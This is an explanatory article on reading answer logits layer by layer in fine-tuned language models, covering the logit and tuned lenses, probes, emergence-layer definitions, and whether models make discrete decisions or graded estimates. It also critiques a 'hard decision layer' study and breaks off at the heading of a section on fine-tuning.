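# Discrete decisions or graded estimates in fine-tuned models: what layer-by-layer readouts of answer logits show

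## What does a layer-by-layer readout of answer logits measure?

A large language model processes text through a stack of layers, usually a few dozen, and the user sees only the output of the last one. The earlier layers produce vectors of numbers, and anyone who has the model's weights can apply the model's final output step to them. Doing this at every layer gives a series of provisional scores for each possible answer. Researchers use these scores to study models that answer multiple-choice questions, classify inputs or give ratings. They look for the layer at which the correct answer begins to score highest and for how suddenly this happens, and they treat both as evidence of how the model reached its answer.

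### From tokens to logits

A transformer, the design behind nearly all current language models, first splits its input into tokens, which can be words, parts of words, digits or punctuation marks. Different models split text in different places. Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct splits "Colosseum" into four tokens, an example from *PatchLens* (Lincroft, Chan and colleagues, 2026), which describes a browser tool for showing non-experts what happens inside a model.

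The model starts from a stored vector for each token. Every layer then computes an update and adds it to the vector. One part of the update, attention, carries information over from other token positions. The other part, the multilayer perceptron (MLP), works on each position by itself. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of methods for studying the internals of neural networks, write the step as

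h_ℓ = h_{ℓ−1} + Attn_ℓ(h_{ℓ−1}) + MLP_ℓ(h′_ℓ)

where h_ℓ is the vector after layer ℓ and h′_ℓ is the vector halfway through the layer, once attention has made its addition. Researchers call this running total the residual stream. After any number of layers it equals the starting vector plus the sum of everything the layers have added so far. A later layer can still cancel what an earlier one wrote, by adding its negative.

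In models that generate text, each position can attend only to itself and earlier positions. The last position of a prompt is therefore the only one with access to the whole question, and the model predicts the first token of its answer there. Readouts of answers normally use the residual stream at that position.

After the last layer, the model multiplies the vector by the unembedding matrix, W_U, which has one row for every token in the vocabulary. The product is one score per token, its logit. In the largest version of GPT-2, OpenAI's model of 2019, there are 48 layers, the vectors have 1,600 entries and the vocabulary has 50,257 tokens, so the last step turns 1,600 numbers into 50,257. The softmax function converts logits z into probabilities:

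p(v) = exp(z(v)) / Σ_u exp(z(u))

Adding the same constant to every logit does not change the probabilities, which depend only on the differences between logits. Most of the measures below therefore compare the logits of different answers instead of using any single logit alone.

### The logit lens

The logit lens applies the output step early. For layer ℓ,

z_ℓ = W_U · norm(h_ℓ)

where norm is the model's own final normalisation. At the last layer the formula returns the model's actual output, as Petrowitsch, Connors and Kapulkin (2026) point out in *Reading Fine-Tuning Diffs Through Lenses*. At an earlier layer it returns what the output would have been if every remaining layer had added nothing. Belrose, Ostrovsky and colleagues (2023), in *Eliciting Latent Predictions from Transformers with the Tuned Lens*, derive it in just this way, by setting the later updates to zero. For this reason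 *What do your logits know?* (2026) uses the term "pseudo-logits" for the result. A course page, Northeastern University's *Week 1*, has a handy illustration: for the prompt "Miles Davis plays the", the top token moves with depth from "thing" to "jazz" to "horn" and ends at "trumpet".

Simplified accounts, including that course page, leave norm out of the formula, but it affects the logits. Vaithinathan Aravindan and Kejriwal (2026) explain in *The Hard Decision Layer*, a study of multiple-choice answering, that norm is applied first because training fitted W_U to vectors that had already passed through the final normalisation. That step rescales the vector to a standard size and multiplies each coordinate by a learned factor. A raw vector from layer 10 lacks the learned factors and may be far shorter than one from layer 40, so the two sets of logits would not be directly comparable.

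The formula also shows how narrow the readout is. With two possible answers, "1" and "2", the difference between their logits is

z_ℓ("1") − z_ℓ("2") = (w₁ − w₂) · norm(h_ℓ)

where w₁ and w₂ are the rows of W_U for the two tokens. That is the component of the normalised vector along one fixed direction, in a space of 1,600 or more. Anything the model holds at right angles to it leaves the difference unchanged. And because norm divides by the overall size of the vector, a layer that writes a great deal of unrelated material can shrink the difference without touching the answer at all.

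The formula suits transformers that normalise the input to each component but not the residual stream itself, as most current language models do. Some older designs normalise the stream after every addition, so the lens has to be adapted. *The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior* (2025), which studies a chess-playing network of this kind, sets the later updates to zero but keeps the later normalisations. Layer positions are also not always directly comparable between papers. *From Early Encoding to Late Suppression* (2026), which studies character counting, takes two readings per layer, one before attention and one before the MLP. Some authors number layers from zero and others from one, so a one-layer difference between two papers may only reflect the numbering.

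The method comes from *interpreting GPT* (2020), a blog post by the pseudonymous writer nostalgebraist, who applied GPT-2's output matrix to the vectors at each layer while the model processed part of the abstract of the GPT-3 paper. The earliest layers gave nonsense or shallow guesses, such as words of the right part of speech. A decent guess appeared somewhere in the middle, and the later layers refined it. Some cases broke this pattern. Given a text that twice contained the phrase "when people say plasma", cut off just before the second "plasma", GPT-2 predicted the word correctly, but it rose to the top of the readout only in the very last layers. Since the model could copy the word from earlier in the prompt, it must have carried the word forward in some form that the readout did not show until the end.

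nostalgebraist also asked why the trick works at all, since one can imagine a model that does the same computation but rotates its vectors at every layer, and on such a model the lens would return garbage. The post suggests two reasons. Layers that add to a running total have little cause to change its coordinates, and weight decay, a common penalty on large weights, favours many small steps over a few big ones. Neither is a guarantee. The post's own caveat is that the lens shows some of what is going on and that the vectors probably hold other information that no view through token logits would reveal.

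### Tuned lenses and linear probes

The tuned lens allows for a change of coordinates between layers. Belrose and colleagues put a fitted affine map (a matrix A_ℓ and an offset b_ℓ) in front of the ordinary lens:

z_ℓ = W_U · norm(A_ℓ h_ℓ + b_ℓ)

They freeze the model and fit one such map per layer to bring the resulting probabilities as close as possible to the model's final ones. They measure closeness with the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which is zero when two distributions are identical and grows as they become more different. The fit doesn't use the correct answers, because its target is the model's own output, whether right or wrong.

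A fine-tuned model may not need its own lens. Belrose and colleagues applied a lens fitted to LLaMA 13B to Vicuna 13B, a chat model fine-tuned from LLaMA. On a set of conversations, it did about as well as a lens fitted to Vicuna directly, and on general text it was at worst 0.3 bits per byte further from the model's output. This is encouraging, but it covers only one pair of models and a broad kind of fine-tuning, so it gives little guidance about a model trained for thousands of steps on a single label token.

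A linear probe drops the model's output step altogether. The researcher collects vectors from one layer along with the true value of some property, and fits

ŷ = g(W h_ℓ + b)

where g is the softmax for a category and the identity for a number. Alain and Bengio (2016) introduced the method in *Understanding intermediate layers using linear classifier probes*. Since the probe learns its own directions, it can pick up a quantity that never shows in the answer logits, such as how far an input lies from the boundary between two classes. The price is a weaker link to behaviour. As Barez and colleagues stress, an accurate probe establishes that the information is present in the vector, and the model may never use it. The logit lens reads along directions that the output step does use, but only for the last layer is it certain that the reading is what the model acts on.

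### From logits to a depth

When a question has a fixed set of answers, researchers record at each layer only the logits of the allowed answer tokens, such as "A", "B", "C" and "D", and discard the tens of thousands of others. Each label has to be a single token, or it has no single logit to record. Vaithinathan Aravindan and Kejriwal checked this when they replaced the letters with Arabic and Roman numerals.

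At the output layer, this restriction makes little difference. *Analyzing the Generalization and Reliability of Steering Vectors* (2024) reports that with two-option prompts, the two highest logits in the whole vocabulary consistently belonged to "A" and "B". This isn't guaranteed at middle layers, where all four answer tokens may rank thousands of places down, behind fragments of unrelated words. The restricted readout will still put one of them first, so an answer that "leads" at an early layer may be far from the top of the full vocabulary ranking.

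From the remaining scores come four measures. The correct-answer rank is the place of the correct token among the allowed ones, with 1 for the highest logit. (Ranks over the full vocabulary, which nostalgebraist plotted, are a different quantity and much larger.) The answer margin is the logit of the correct token c minus the highest logit among the other allowed answers:

m_ℓ = z_ℓ(c) − max_{a≠c} z_ℓ(a)

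The logit margin is positive exactly when the correct answer leads, and its size shows by how much, which the rank does not. Accuracy at layer ℓ is the share of questions for which the correct token has rank 1. A readout unrelated to the question scores about 25 per cent with four options and about 50 per cent with two. The emergence layer is the first layer at which the correct answer leads by some stated criterion, and the choice of criterion matters more than one might expect.

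Take a model with five layers and a question whose correct answer is "2". The logits are invented.

| Layer | Logit of "1" | Logit of "2" | Answer margin | Leader |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3.1 | 2.6 | −0.5 | "1" |
| 2 | 2.8 | 3.2 | +0.4 | "2" |
| 3 | 4.0 | 3.7 | −0.3 | "1" |
| 4 | 4.4 | 6.9 | +2.5 | "2" |
| 5 | 5.0 | 9.1 | +4.1 | "2" |

The same ten numbers give different emergence layers depending on the definition. If the emergence layer is the first layer at which the correct answer leads, it is layer 2, 40 per cent of the way through the model. If it is the layer from which the correct answer stays ahead, it is layer 4, 80 per cent of the way through. If the correct answer must lead by at least 3, it is layer 5.

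The first two rules are both reasonable, but they tend to err in opposite directions. First lead can easily give too early a layer. If the leader at each layer were chosen at random from two tokens, the correct one would have led at least once by layer 3 in seven cases out of eight. Adjacent layers in a real model share most of their vector, so the leader changes less often than it would by chance. But the early readout may favour one token, such as "1", whatever the input, which is a known fault of the logit lens. Every question whose answer is "1" then gets an emergence layer of 1, although nothing has emerged. Last change of leader ignores any lead that the answer later loses, so it discounts most chance leads. It still gives layer 1 if "1" leads from the first layer to the last. It can also put emergence many layers later because of a brief late change of leader when the two logits are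 almost level.

The last-change rule is close to what Lioubashevski, Schlank and colleagues (2024) call the saturation layer in *Looking Beyond The Top-1*, which is the layer after which the model's top token stays the same to the end. They apply it to the whole vocabulary and to whichever token the model finally picks. When the model ends up wrong, its picked answer still has a saturation layer, but the correct answer has no last-change emergence layer, though it may well have had a first lead. An average last-change emergence layer therefore covers only the questions that the model gets right. Fine-tuning usually enlarges that set, and the added questions may be harder, so the average can shift even if every old question behaves exactly as before. Comparing the two models on the questions that both answer correctly avoids this.

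Vaithinathan Aravindan and Kejriwal use a third kind of rule. They compute, over all questions, the mean rank at each layer of the answer that the model eventually gives, and pick out the layer where this mean falls most steeply:

ℓ* = argmax_ℓ ( r̄_{ℓ−1} − r̄_ℓ )

(The paper's formula has the two terms in the opposite order, but its text clearly describes a fall.) The calculation gives one layer for each model and dataset, and no value for individual questions. If ten questions each flipped from wrong to right within a single layer, one at each layer from 11 to 20, their average accuracy would rise gradually even though each change was sudden. A steep average curve therefore means that many questions changed at the same depth, but a shallow one is compatible with both sudden and slow changes, which only the margins of individual questions can distinguish.

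### Fine-tuning, LoRA and two losses

The models in question have gone through fine-tuning. Developers first train a model on a very large body of general text, then continue training it on a smaller set of examples of one task, such as reviews with their star ratings. Full fine-tuning adjusts every weight. For big models that is expensive, and many experiments use LoRA (low-rank adaptation) in its place, which Hu, Shen and colleagues (2021) proposed in a paper of that name. LoRA freezes each original weight matrix W₀ and trains a small addition to it:

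W = W₀ + BA

B has only r columns and A only r rows, with r often below 20. For a 4,096 by 4,096 matrix, r = 8 gives 65,536 trainable numbers, compared with 16.8 million in full fine-tuning. B starts at zero, so training starts from the original model. Hu and colleagues adapted only the attention weights. If an experiment does the same, W_U and the final normalisation don't change, so any difference between the readouts before and after fine-tuning must come from the residual stream. If training also changes W_U, the same vector gives different logits, and a shift in the emergence layer could come from the change in W_U.

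What fine-tuning pushes the model towards depends on the training objective, which consists of a target and a loss, the number that training makes as small as it can. Two losses cover most of the cases here. Cross-entropy on a label token is the negative log-probability of the correct token y:

L = −log p(y) = −z(y) + log Σ_v exp(z(v))

With only two tokens, the loss reduces to log(1 + exp(−m)), where m is the answer margin at the last layer. In the example above, the final margin of 4.1 gives a loss of about 0.02. If the model had stopped at layer 3, where the margin was −0.3, the loss would have been about 0.85. Cross-entropy does not depend on the order of the labels. If the correct rating is "5" and the model gives it a probability of 0.1, the loss is the same whether the other 0.9 is on "4" or on "1".

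Squared error on a number does take account of distance:

L = (ŷ − y)²

For a true rating of 5, the squared error is 1 for a prediction of 4 and 16 for a prediction of 1. Two common ways to produce the numerical prediction ŷ are to add a small output layer that maps the final vector to a single value and to average the digits "1" to "5", weighted by their probabilities. With an extra output layer, the loss never involves the logits of the digit tokens, so a logit lens on those tokens reads directions that the loss did not directly train.

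Both losses depend only on the last layer's output. A model whose answer leads from layer 10 onwards can have the same loss on every example as a model whose answer appears at layer 30, so the objective does not specify the profile across depth. Researchers have to measure that profile, and they hope it carries information that the final answers lack. Two fine-tuned models may give the same labels to the same inputs, one because it has learned to pick a category, the other because it estimates a quantity and converts it into a token near the last layer. The readout is meant to distinguish these cases by the layer at which the correct token takes the lead and how abruptly its margin grows.

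## What separates a discrete decision from a graded estimate?

Suppose a developer fine-tunes a model to read packing lists and answer "2" if the total weight is over 50 kilograms and "1" if it is under. Lists totaling 51 and 90 kilograms should both get "2". The two hypotheses differ on whether the model, when it reaches that answer, still represents roughly how far the total is over the limit or only that it is over.

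Let x be the total weight in kilograms minus 50, and let u be the internal variable that the later layers turn into an answer token. The discrete-decision hypothesis is that u takes one of a few values, one per category and perhaps one more for "no idea", so u is the same for 51 kilograms as for 90. The graded-estimate hypothesis is that u varies continuously with x, for instance as u = g·x plus some noise. In a mixed case, the model first forms a graded estimate e, then a later layer compares e with a threshold c, and after that the answer depends only on whether e exceeds c.

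The difference between a discrete decision and a graded estimate is partly a matter of degree. A variable such as u = tanh(k·x) is nearly proportional to x when k is small and nearly a switch when k is large. Since the model normally outputs the token with the highest logit, however small its lead, every model that answers with one token applies a threshold at the end. Under the graded hypothesis this is the only threshold, while in the mixed case there is one inside the layers, so the two can differ only in the depth of the threshold.

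Psychologists have argued for decades over the same distinction in human memory. In a recognition test, people study a list of words and later say whether a given word was on it. McAdoo, Key and Gronlund describe two families of models in *Stimulus Effects and the Mediation of Recognition Memory*. In a discrete-state model, a person either detects a studied word or has no information about it and guesses. Studying the word three times instead of once only raises the chance of detection. In signal detection theory, every word evokes some strength of memory on a continuous scale, and the person says "old" if the strength exceeds a criterion. *The simultaneous recognition of multiple words* offers a counterpart to the mixed case. Discrete-state models gave the better compromise between fit and simplicity, but the paper allows that the all-or-none states may rest on a continuous signal that the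 demands of the task divide into discrete states.

### What each hypothesis predicts

For the packing lists, the predictions are as follows. "Margin" means the answer margin at a layer where u already drives the answer logits.

| | Discrete decision | Graded estimate | Graded estimate feeding a threshold |
|---|---|---|---|
| Margin within a category | The same at 51 kg and 90 kg | Grows with distance from 50 kg | Grows before the threshold, flat after it |
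| Errors | Wherever the model picks the wrong category; margin can be large | Mostly near 50 kg, with small margins | Mostly near 50 kg; margin can be large |
| Margins over many lists | Separate clusters | A continuous spread that follows the weights | Spread before the threshold, clusters after it |
| Which of two lists over 50 kg is heavier? | Chance | Above chance, and better for larger differences | Above chance if the estimate is still available |

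The first row holds only for lists that put the model in the same internal state. Suppose a discrete model has a margin of 4 when it finds the right category and an average margin of 0 when it guesses. If it finds the category for 20 per cent of lists at 51 kilograms and all lists at 90 kilograms, the mean margin is 0.8 at 51 and 4 at 90. The mean grows with weight even though the margin for any single list doesn't encode how heavy that list is.

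Kellen and Klauer avoided this problem in a memory experiment, as McAdoo and colleagues describe. Participants saw three or four words, only one of which they had studied, and ranked them by how likely they were to have studied each. The analysis kept only the trials on which the studied word was not ranked first. On the discrete account, participants failed to detect the word on those trials and had to guess, so it should come second equally often whether they had studied it once or three times. On the continuous account, some memory strength remains, so a word studied three times should come second more often. For example, with three options and independent Gaussian noise of standard deviation 1, a correct option that lies one standard deviation above the others on average comes second in 69 per cent of the cases where it misses first place. If it lies two above, the figure is 83 per cent.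 Pure guessing gives 50 per cent in both cases.

This test can be applied to answer logits almost unchanged, because a readout already ranks the options. It needs at least three options and two levels of difficulty, and researchers would have to correct for any general preference for one letter. Results in people are mixed. The ranking test favoured continuous memory, while a related test on confidence ratings favoured discrete states. McAdoo and colleagues also found that a more permissive discrete model fitted ranking data about as well as signal detection did. Malejka and colleagues later argued that discrete detection could produce the ranking result if it depended on the contrast between the words shown. *Ranking Tasks in Recognition Memory* tested that mechanism directly and favoured signal detection.

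The two experiments by McAdoo and colleagues may explain some of the disagreement. Confidence ratings fitted the continuous account when the unstudied words were similar in meaning to the studied ones, and the discrete account when they were dissimilar. If language models behave similarly, a result from easy, well-separated categories is weak evidence of how the same model handles close ones.

The location of errors does little to separate a discrete decision from a graded estimate. A graded model makes most of its mistakes near 50 kilograms, but so does a discrete model that has more trouble finding the category there. The size of the margin on wrong answers is more informative, although its meaning depends on the exact model. *Spatial Memory Activity Distributions Indicate the Hippocampus Operates in a Continuous Manner* took "very sure" errors as evidence against discrete memory, because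 the threshold model it tested did not allow a detected item to be wrong. That assumption does not apply to a fine-tuned model, which can put a list in the wrong category. Large margins on wrong answers near the boundary would therefore fit a discrete decision or the mixed case better than a graded estimate with little noise.

The distribution of margins depends on the test set as well as on the model. If most lists weigh either 20 or 80 kilograms, even a graded estimate gives two clusters, so the weights need to cover the range evenly. A discrete variable can also look graded if the readout is noisy, because two equally large Gaussian clusters merge into a single peak when their centres lie less than two standard deviations apart.

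A comparison task tests for magnitude more directly. The model sees two lists, both over the limit, and has to name the heavier one. A variable that records only "over" can't distinguish them. But success doesn't show that u is graded, because the model might compare the lists without using u. The model might also fail because fine-tuning on one question has damaged its ability to follow another. Running the original model on the same pairs helps with both problems. In the mixed case, the result depends on the layer at which the model compares the lists. Attention at a given layer reads what earlier layers left at each list's tokens, so it can pick up an estimate before a later layer reduces it to a category.

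In the preprint *Categorical Perception in Large Language Model Hidden States*, Cacioli (2026) tested six models that he did not fine-tune himself. When asked which of two numbers was larger, four of them were right at least 99.9 per cent of the time, so accuracy varied too little to be useful for comparison. He instead compared the size of the logit difference between the two options. For Llama-3-8B-Instruct, it averaged 8.39 when the numbers lay on either side of a boundary at 10 and 7.77 when they lay on the same side, with the ratio between the numbers held equal. The model could therefore distinguish magnitudes within each category, and crossing the boundary increased the logit difference slightly.

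Cacioli also tested several templates against the distances between the models' internal vectors for different numbers. In one template, distance depended only on the logarithms of the two numbers. Another also added a fixed amount whenever the pair straddled the boundary. The second template fitted better at every layer in his main comparison in all six models, though only slightly better at the boundary of 10 (a best correlation of 0.940 against 0.921 for Llama-3-8B-Instruct). So a representation can be graded and still have a step at the boundary, which neither a purely discrete nor a purely graded hypothesis describes.

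The step at 10 probably has more to do with how people write numbers than with any decision, since 10 is where numbers gain a second digit. The second template's advantage vanished at a control boundary of 15 and at the boundary between "cold" and "hot" temperatures, around 22 °C. For the packing lists, 50 kilograms is therefore a much better limit than 100, where numbers gain a third digit.

### An abrupt curve from a graded variable

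Papers most often plot accuracy by layer, and an abrupt rise in that curve looks like a decision. Memory research shows how inferences from the shape of a curve can fail. Researchers long plotted correct "old" responses against false ones at different levels of caution, expecting discrete states to produce a straight line and continuous strength to produce a curved one. The lines were nearly always curved. Others then pointed out that discrete models also produce curved lines under looser assumptions about how people turn a state into a confidence rating, so the shape could no longer settle the question.

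The same thing happens with depth. Take a graded estimate, and from here on let x be the distance from the boundary on the correct side, so that x is positive for every list. At a given layer let the answer margin be

m = g·x + ε

where g is how strongly the layer's readout reflects x, and ε is Gaussian noise with mean 0 and standard deviation s. A transformer returns the same logits each time it gets the same prompt, so the noise here stands for differences between prompts of equal weight, such as their wording or the order of the items. The answer is correct when m is above zero:

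accuracy = P(ε > −g·x) = Φ(g·x / s)

where Φ(z) is the probability that a standard Gaussian variable falls below z. Now let g be 0 up to some layer and 2 from that layer on, and take lists with x/s = 1. Accuracy goes from Φ(0) = 50 per cent to Φ(2), or about 98 per cent, in a single layer. The variable is graded by construction. What changed abruptly was how well the readout reflects it.

Varying x brings the gradation back:

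| Distance from the boundary, x/s | Accuracy before | Accuracy after | Mean margin after |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 50% | 69% | 0.5 s |
| 0.5 | 50% | 84% | 1 s |
| 1 | 50% | 98% | 2 s |
| 2 | 50% | over 99.9% | 4 s |

Accuracy is nearly the same in the last two rows, but the margin doubles. An experiment that used only clear-cut lists and recorded only whether the answer was right would show accuracy rising suddenly to nearly 100 per cent, but not the doubling of the margin.

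Accuracy can jump at a layer even if the estimate was already present in earlier layers, because accuracy depends only on the ratio of g to s. Suppose g stays at 2 and the noise s is 20 times larger before the jump than after it. Accuracy is then Φ(0.1), about 54 per cent, before the jump and again 98 per cent after it. In this case, the layer only removes unrelated variation that had obscured the estimate in the readout.

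A change of bias can have a similar effect. Signal detection theory separates sensitivity, how well the evidence distinguishes the two cases, from the criterion, the point at which the observer switches answers. As *Benefits of multinomial processing tree models with discrete and continuous variables* explains, changing the share of old words in a test should move the criterion but not sensitivity. In a readout, adding a constant to the logit of "2" shifts the criterion. Let g = 1 and x/s = 1, with half the lists on each side of 50 kilograms, and suppose an early layer favours "2" by 2s on every input. Accuracy is Φ(3), 99.9 per cent, on the heavy lists and Φ(−1), 16 per cent, on the light ones, which averages 58 per cent. If the next layer removes the constant, accuracy becomes 84 per cent on both, so the average rises by 26 points even though the readout carries the same information about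 weight.

### A smooth curve from discrete flips

Questions that each flip at a different layer, like the ten in the earlier example, also give a simple formula. Until some layer the readout of each list is a coin toss, and from that layer on it is right. Let the flips fall evenly over 20 layers, 5 per cent of lists at each. After layer ℓ, a share ℓ/20 has flipped and the rest are right half the time:

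accuracy = ℓ/20 + ½ (1 − ℓ/20) = 0.5 + 0.025 ℓ

The average climbs by 2.5 points a layer from 50 to 100 per cent, a perfectly straight line.

A graded variable can produce the same line. It only needs a g that grows with depth so that Φ(g·x/s) matches the formula. For lists at a single distance from the boundary, these are the values:

| Layer | Accuracy | Discrete: share of lists flipped | Graded: g·x/s |
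|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 0% | 0 |
| 5 | 62.5% | 25% | 0.32 |
| 10 | 75% | 50% | 0.67 |
| 15 | 87.5% | 75% | 1.15 |
| 19 | 97.5% | 95% | 1.96 |

(The match fails at layer 20 only because Gaussian noise never allows exactly 100 per cent.) The line need not be straight. Discrete flips reproduce any rising accuracy curve A(ℓ) between 50 and 100 per cent if a share 2A(ℓ) − 1 has flipped by layer ℓ. A graded estimate reproduces the same curve if g·x/s equals Φ⁻¹(A(ℓ)), where Φ⁻¹ is the inverse of Φ. Average accuracy by layer therefore cannot separate the two hypotheses, however many questions are averaged.

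Neuroscientists ran into this problem with averages over time. While a monkey judges which way a cloud of dots is moving, the average firing rate of neurons in its lateral intraparietal cortex ramps up or down, and many researchers had interpreted the ramp as a gradual build-up of evidence. In *Single-trial spike trains in parietal cortex reveal discrete steps during decision-making*, Latimer, Yates and colleagues (2015) fitted models to individual trials instead. For 31 of 40 neurons, a step at a different time on each trial fitted better than a gradual ramp. A critical reply, *cause for pause* (2016), accepted that steps at scattered times could produce the same average as gradual changes.

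The dispute over individual trials continued. Zoltowski et al. (2019), in *Discrete Stepping and Nonlinear Ramping Dynamics Underlie Spiking Responses of LIP Neurons*, made the ramping model more flexible, and it then accounted for about as many neurons as the stepping model. Steinemann, Stine and colleagues (2024), in *Direct observation of the neural computations underlying a single decision*, recorded up to 203 neurons at once to follow a single decision without averaging over trials. The combined signal wandered and spread out over time, as expected from gradual, noisy accumulation. This is evidence for a graded variable at the population level, but it doesn't settle how single neurons behave.

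*Darkness Visible* (2026) followed 204,800 tokens of text through a 12-layer language model with a tuned lens and recorded the layer at which the correct next token first ranked top. These layers were scattered, with none accounting for more than about 6 per cent of the tokens. Average accuracy rose from 9 per cent after the first layer to 39 per cent after the last, by at most 6 points at a time. This pattern resembles the derivation above, but it is weaker evidence for discrete flips than it seems, because a token has a layer where it first ranks top whether its logit rises gradually or jumps. The correct token ranked top at some layer in 47 per cent of cases, so in at least 8 per cent it led and then lost the lead, which a model of one permanent flip per item leaves out.

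### Plotting single items against magnitude

A researcher can tell a discrete decision from a graded estimate by plotting the margins of single items against the quantity asked about. For the packing lists, the weights could range from 10 to 90 kilograms, closely spaced around 50, with perhaps twenty differently worded lists at each weight. The plot for each layer would show z("2") − z("1") against weight, with one dot per list. This signed difference is better than the answer margin here because the answer margin reverses the order of subtraction at the boundary, which would flip one half of the plot upside down.

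A graded estimate produces a sloping band of dots, while a discrete decision produces two flat bands, with each list near 50 kilograms falling in one or the other. In the mixed case, the sloping band changes into two flat bands at some layer. Averaging the twenty lists at each weight would hide these differences again. If 60 per cent of the lists at 52 kilograms are in the upper band and 40 per cent are in the lower, their mean lies between the bands, and the means across all weights form a smooth S-shaped curve that looks like a graded estimate.

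Published depth curves can rarely be used to make this kind of plot. For example, Vaithinathan Aravindan and Kejriwal averaged over 100 questions per dataset, and their questions had no magnitude to vary.

Even item-level curves can fail to show whether a model is making a discrete decision or a graded estimate. *Slowly evolving dopaminergic activity modulates the moment-to-moment probability of reward-related self-timed movements* tried to sort single trials of a neural signal into steps and ramps, and about half came out each way. Models are easier to study in some ways, because researchers can record every coordinate of every vector exactly and make as many lists as they like. But the lens can make a graded variable look discrete. If the estimate makes up much of the vector's length, the final normalisation makes it level off as x grows, which produces flat bands. Flat bands also don't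 show whether magnitude survives in directions that the two answer logits do not measure.

An answer that emerges late, like one that emerges abruptly, could come from either a discrete decision or a graded estimate. A model with a graded estimate could use its middle layers to add up the weights, carry the total forward as a magnitude, and turn it into "1" or "2" just before the output. A model with a discrete decision could choose the category equally early, hold it in some other direction of the residual stream, and translate it into an answer token just as late. Both models would have the same late emergence layer, and only causal tests could show when the category was chosen.

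*Addition in Four Movements* (2025) reports a late answer to a question about quantity. Llama-3-8B-Instruct added pairs of three-digit numbers, and across 1,000 problems the correct sum first ranked top between layers 23 and 31 of 32, most often at layer 28. The paper's linear probes suggest that an internal representation of the result matures from about layer 25, and the paper proposes that the model then converts this representation into the output token. The representation could be a graded magnitude or a set of digits already chosen one by one, and the layer at which the answer emerges is consistent with both.

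## Do models settle on an answer at one layer, and does fine-tuning move it?

The most direct published claim that an answer appears abruptly comes from Vaithinathan Aravindan and Kejriwal, who studied multiple-choice questions. They argue that a model settles on its answer at one layer, which they call the hard decision layer, and that neither the dataset nor fine-tuning moves it. Their figures support an abrupt change in one of their four models. In the other three, many answers still change after that layer.

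### The hard decision layer

The four models are instruction-tuned and have between 2 and 8 billion parameters. The questions come from CommonsenseQA (everyday knowledge), QASC (questions that require combining several facts), MMLU-Pro (academic subjects) and SuperGPQA (graduate-level science). The researchers drew 100 questions at random from each dataset and cut each question to four options. The prompt ended with an opening bracket, so that the next token should be the answer letter. They ranked the four letters at every layer with the ordinary logit lens and identified the layer where the letter the model finally chooses gains most in average rank.

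| Model | Parameters | Hard decision layer | Depth | CommonsenseQA accuracy: before, after, final layer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 | 8B | 18 of 32 | 56% | 24%, 63%, 80% |
| Mistral | 7B | 20 of 32 | 63% | 45%, 68%, 76% |
| Qwen3 | 4B | 25 of 36 | 69% | 26%, 87%, 86% |
| Granite 3.3 | 2B | 32 of 40 | 80% | 30%, 56%, 72% |

Qwen's increase from 26 to 87 per cent is the largest in the study. The smallest is Mistral's on SuperGPQA, from 27 to 33 per cent. That 6-point difference is about the size of the sampling error with 100 questions.

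Any curve that isn't flat has a steepest step, so the method would return a "decision layer" even for a model whose answers emerged gradually. The better evidence is that the steepest step fell on the layer in the table in 14 of the 16 combinations of model and dataset, which is more agreement than noise alone would produce. The two exceptions are both on SuperGPQA, where the steepest step was at layer 23 for Llama and layer 33 for Granite. The layer also stayed the same for Qwen and Llama when the researchers used three or five options on QASC instead of four.

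It is less clear what happens at this layer. The four datasets differ widely in difficulty but share the same prompt format and answer letters. If the model finished reasoning at this layer, one might expect the layer to come later for graduate physics than for everyday knowledge. A fixed location fits at least as well with a step that turns an existing preference into a letter. Vaithinathan Aravindan and Kejriwal suggest that the layer has a role specific to multiple-choice answering. In their tests on word problems with free-form answers, Qwen's top token also tended to stabilise around layer 25, though less distinctly.

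Among the four models, larger ones settle on an answer at a smaller fraction of their depth. But the models come from four different developers and differ in many ways besides size.

### How many answers are settled there?

The study includes the mean and standard deviation of the chosen letter's rank at the hard decision layer. These two numbers are enough to work out roughly how often another letter was still ahead. For Llama on MMLU-Pro, the mean rank at layer 18 is 1.97 and the standard deviation 1.05. Let p₂, p₃ and p₄ be the shares of questions on which the eventual answer was in second, third and fourth place. Then

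p₂ + 2p₃ + 3p₄ = 0.97

p₂ + 4p₃ + 9p₄ = 1.05² + 0.97² ≈ 2.04

Since no share can be negative, p₂ + p₃ + p₄ has to lie between 47 and 61 per cent. On about half of the questions or more, then, the letter in the lead at layer 18 was not the one that Llama went on to give. The same calculation for every model and dataset gives these shares, accurate to about a point because the published figures are rounded:

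| Model | QASC | MMLU-Pro | CommonsenseQA | SuperGPQA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen | 4% | 7–8% | 1% | 4% |
| Mistral | 17–22% | 17–23% | 26–29% | 39–42% |
| Llama | 35–37% | 47–61% | 32–38% | 31–40% |
| Granite | 30–38% | 44–59% | 35–46% | 34–44% |

If the ranking were random, the share would be 75 per cent. Qwen's ranks were close to random at layer 24, but at layer 25 the final answer ranked first on nearly every question. "Commitment" is a fair description of that change, at least for the order of the letters. The term is misleading for Llama and Granite, because a third or more of their answers changed in later layers on most datasets.

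Accuracy shows the same difference. On QASC, Qwen goes from 31 to 70 per cent and finishes at 72, while Llama goes from 28 to 59 and finishes at 74. It is unclear what the middle figures, 70 and 59, measure. The captions of the main tables define them as the average over the hard decision layer and all later layers, but the captions of the tables on labels and option counts define them as the accuracy at that layer alone. The same numbers appear in both kinds of table for the same experiment, so at least one definition is probably wrong. Llama gains at least 15 points late under either definition, because even if 59 per cent is an average over layers 18 to 32, at least one of those layers must have scored 59 or lower.

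This affects the paper's suggestion that developers could remove the layers after the hard decision layer with little loss on multiple-choice tasks. For Llama, that would mean removing up to 44 per cent of the model. If the middle figures refer to the hard decision layer itself, stopping there would lower scores by 17 points on CommonsenseQA, 15 on QASC and 14 on MMLU-Pro.

The reversed terms in the paper's formula probably didn't affect the results, since the chosen letter's rank improves at the hard decision layer in every row of the main table.

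The reliance on ranks is a more serious limitation, because ranks ignore the size of a lead. Qwen's jump at layer 25 could be a switch from no preference to a firm one, or a small push to a preference that was already building up. Averages over questions cannot distinguish these, for the reasons given earlier. Wiegreffe, Tafjord and colleagues (2025), in *Answer, Assemble, Ace*, found a case where ranks miss most of the change. They followed Olmo 7B, an open model with published training checkpoints, on a simple task where the prompt states an object's colour and the model picks the letter for that colour. Accuracy rose from near chance to nearly 100 per cent between 80,000 and 100,000 training steps. The logit differences between the letters were still small at 100,000 and 200,000 steps, and widened substantially only after much more training.

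### What fine-tuning changed

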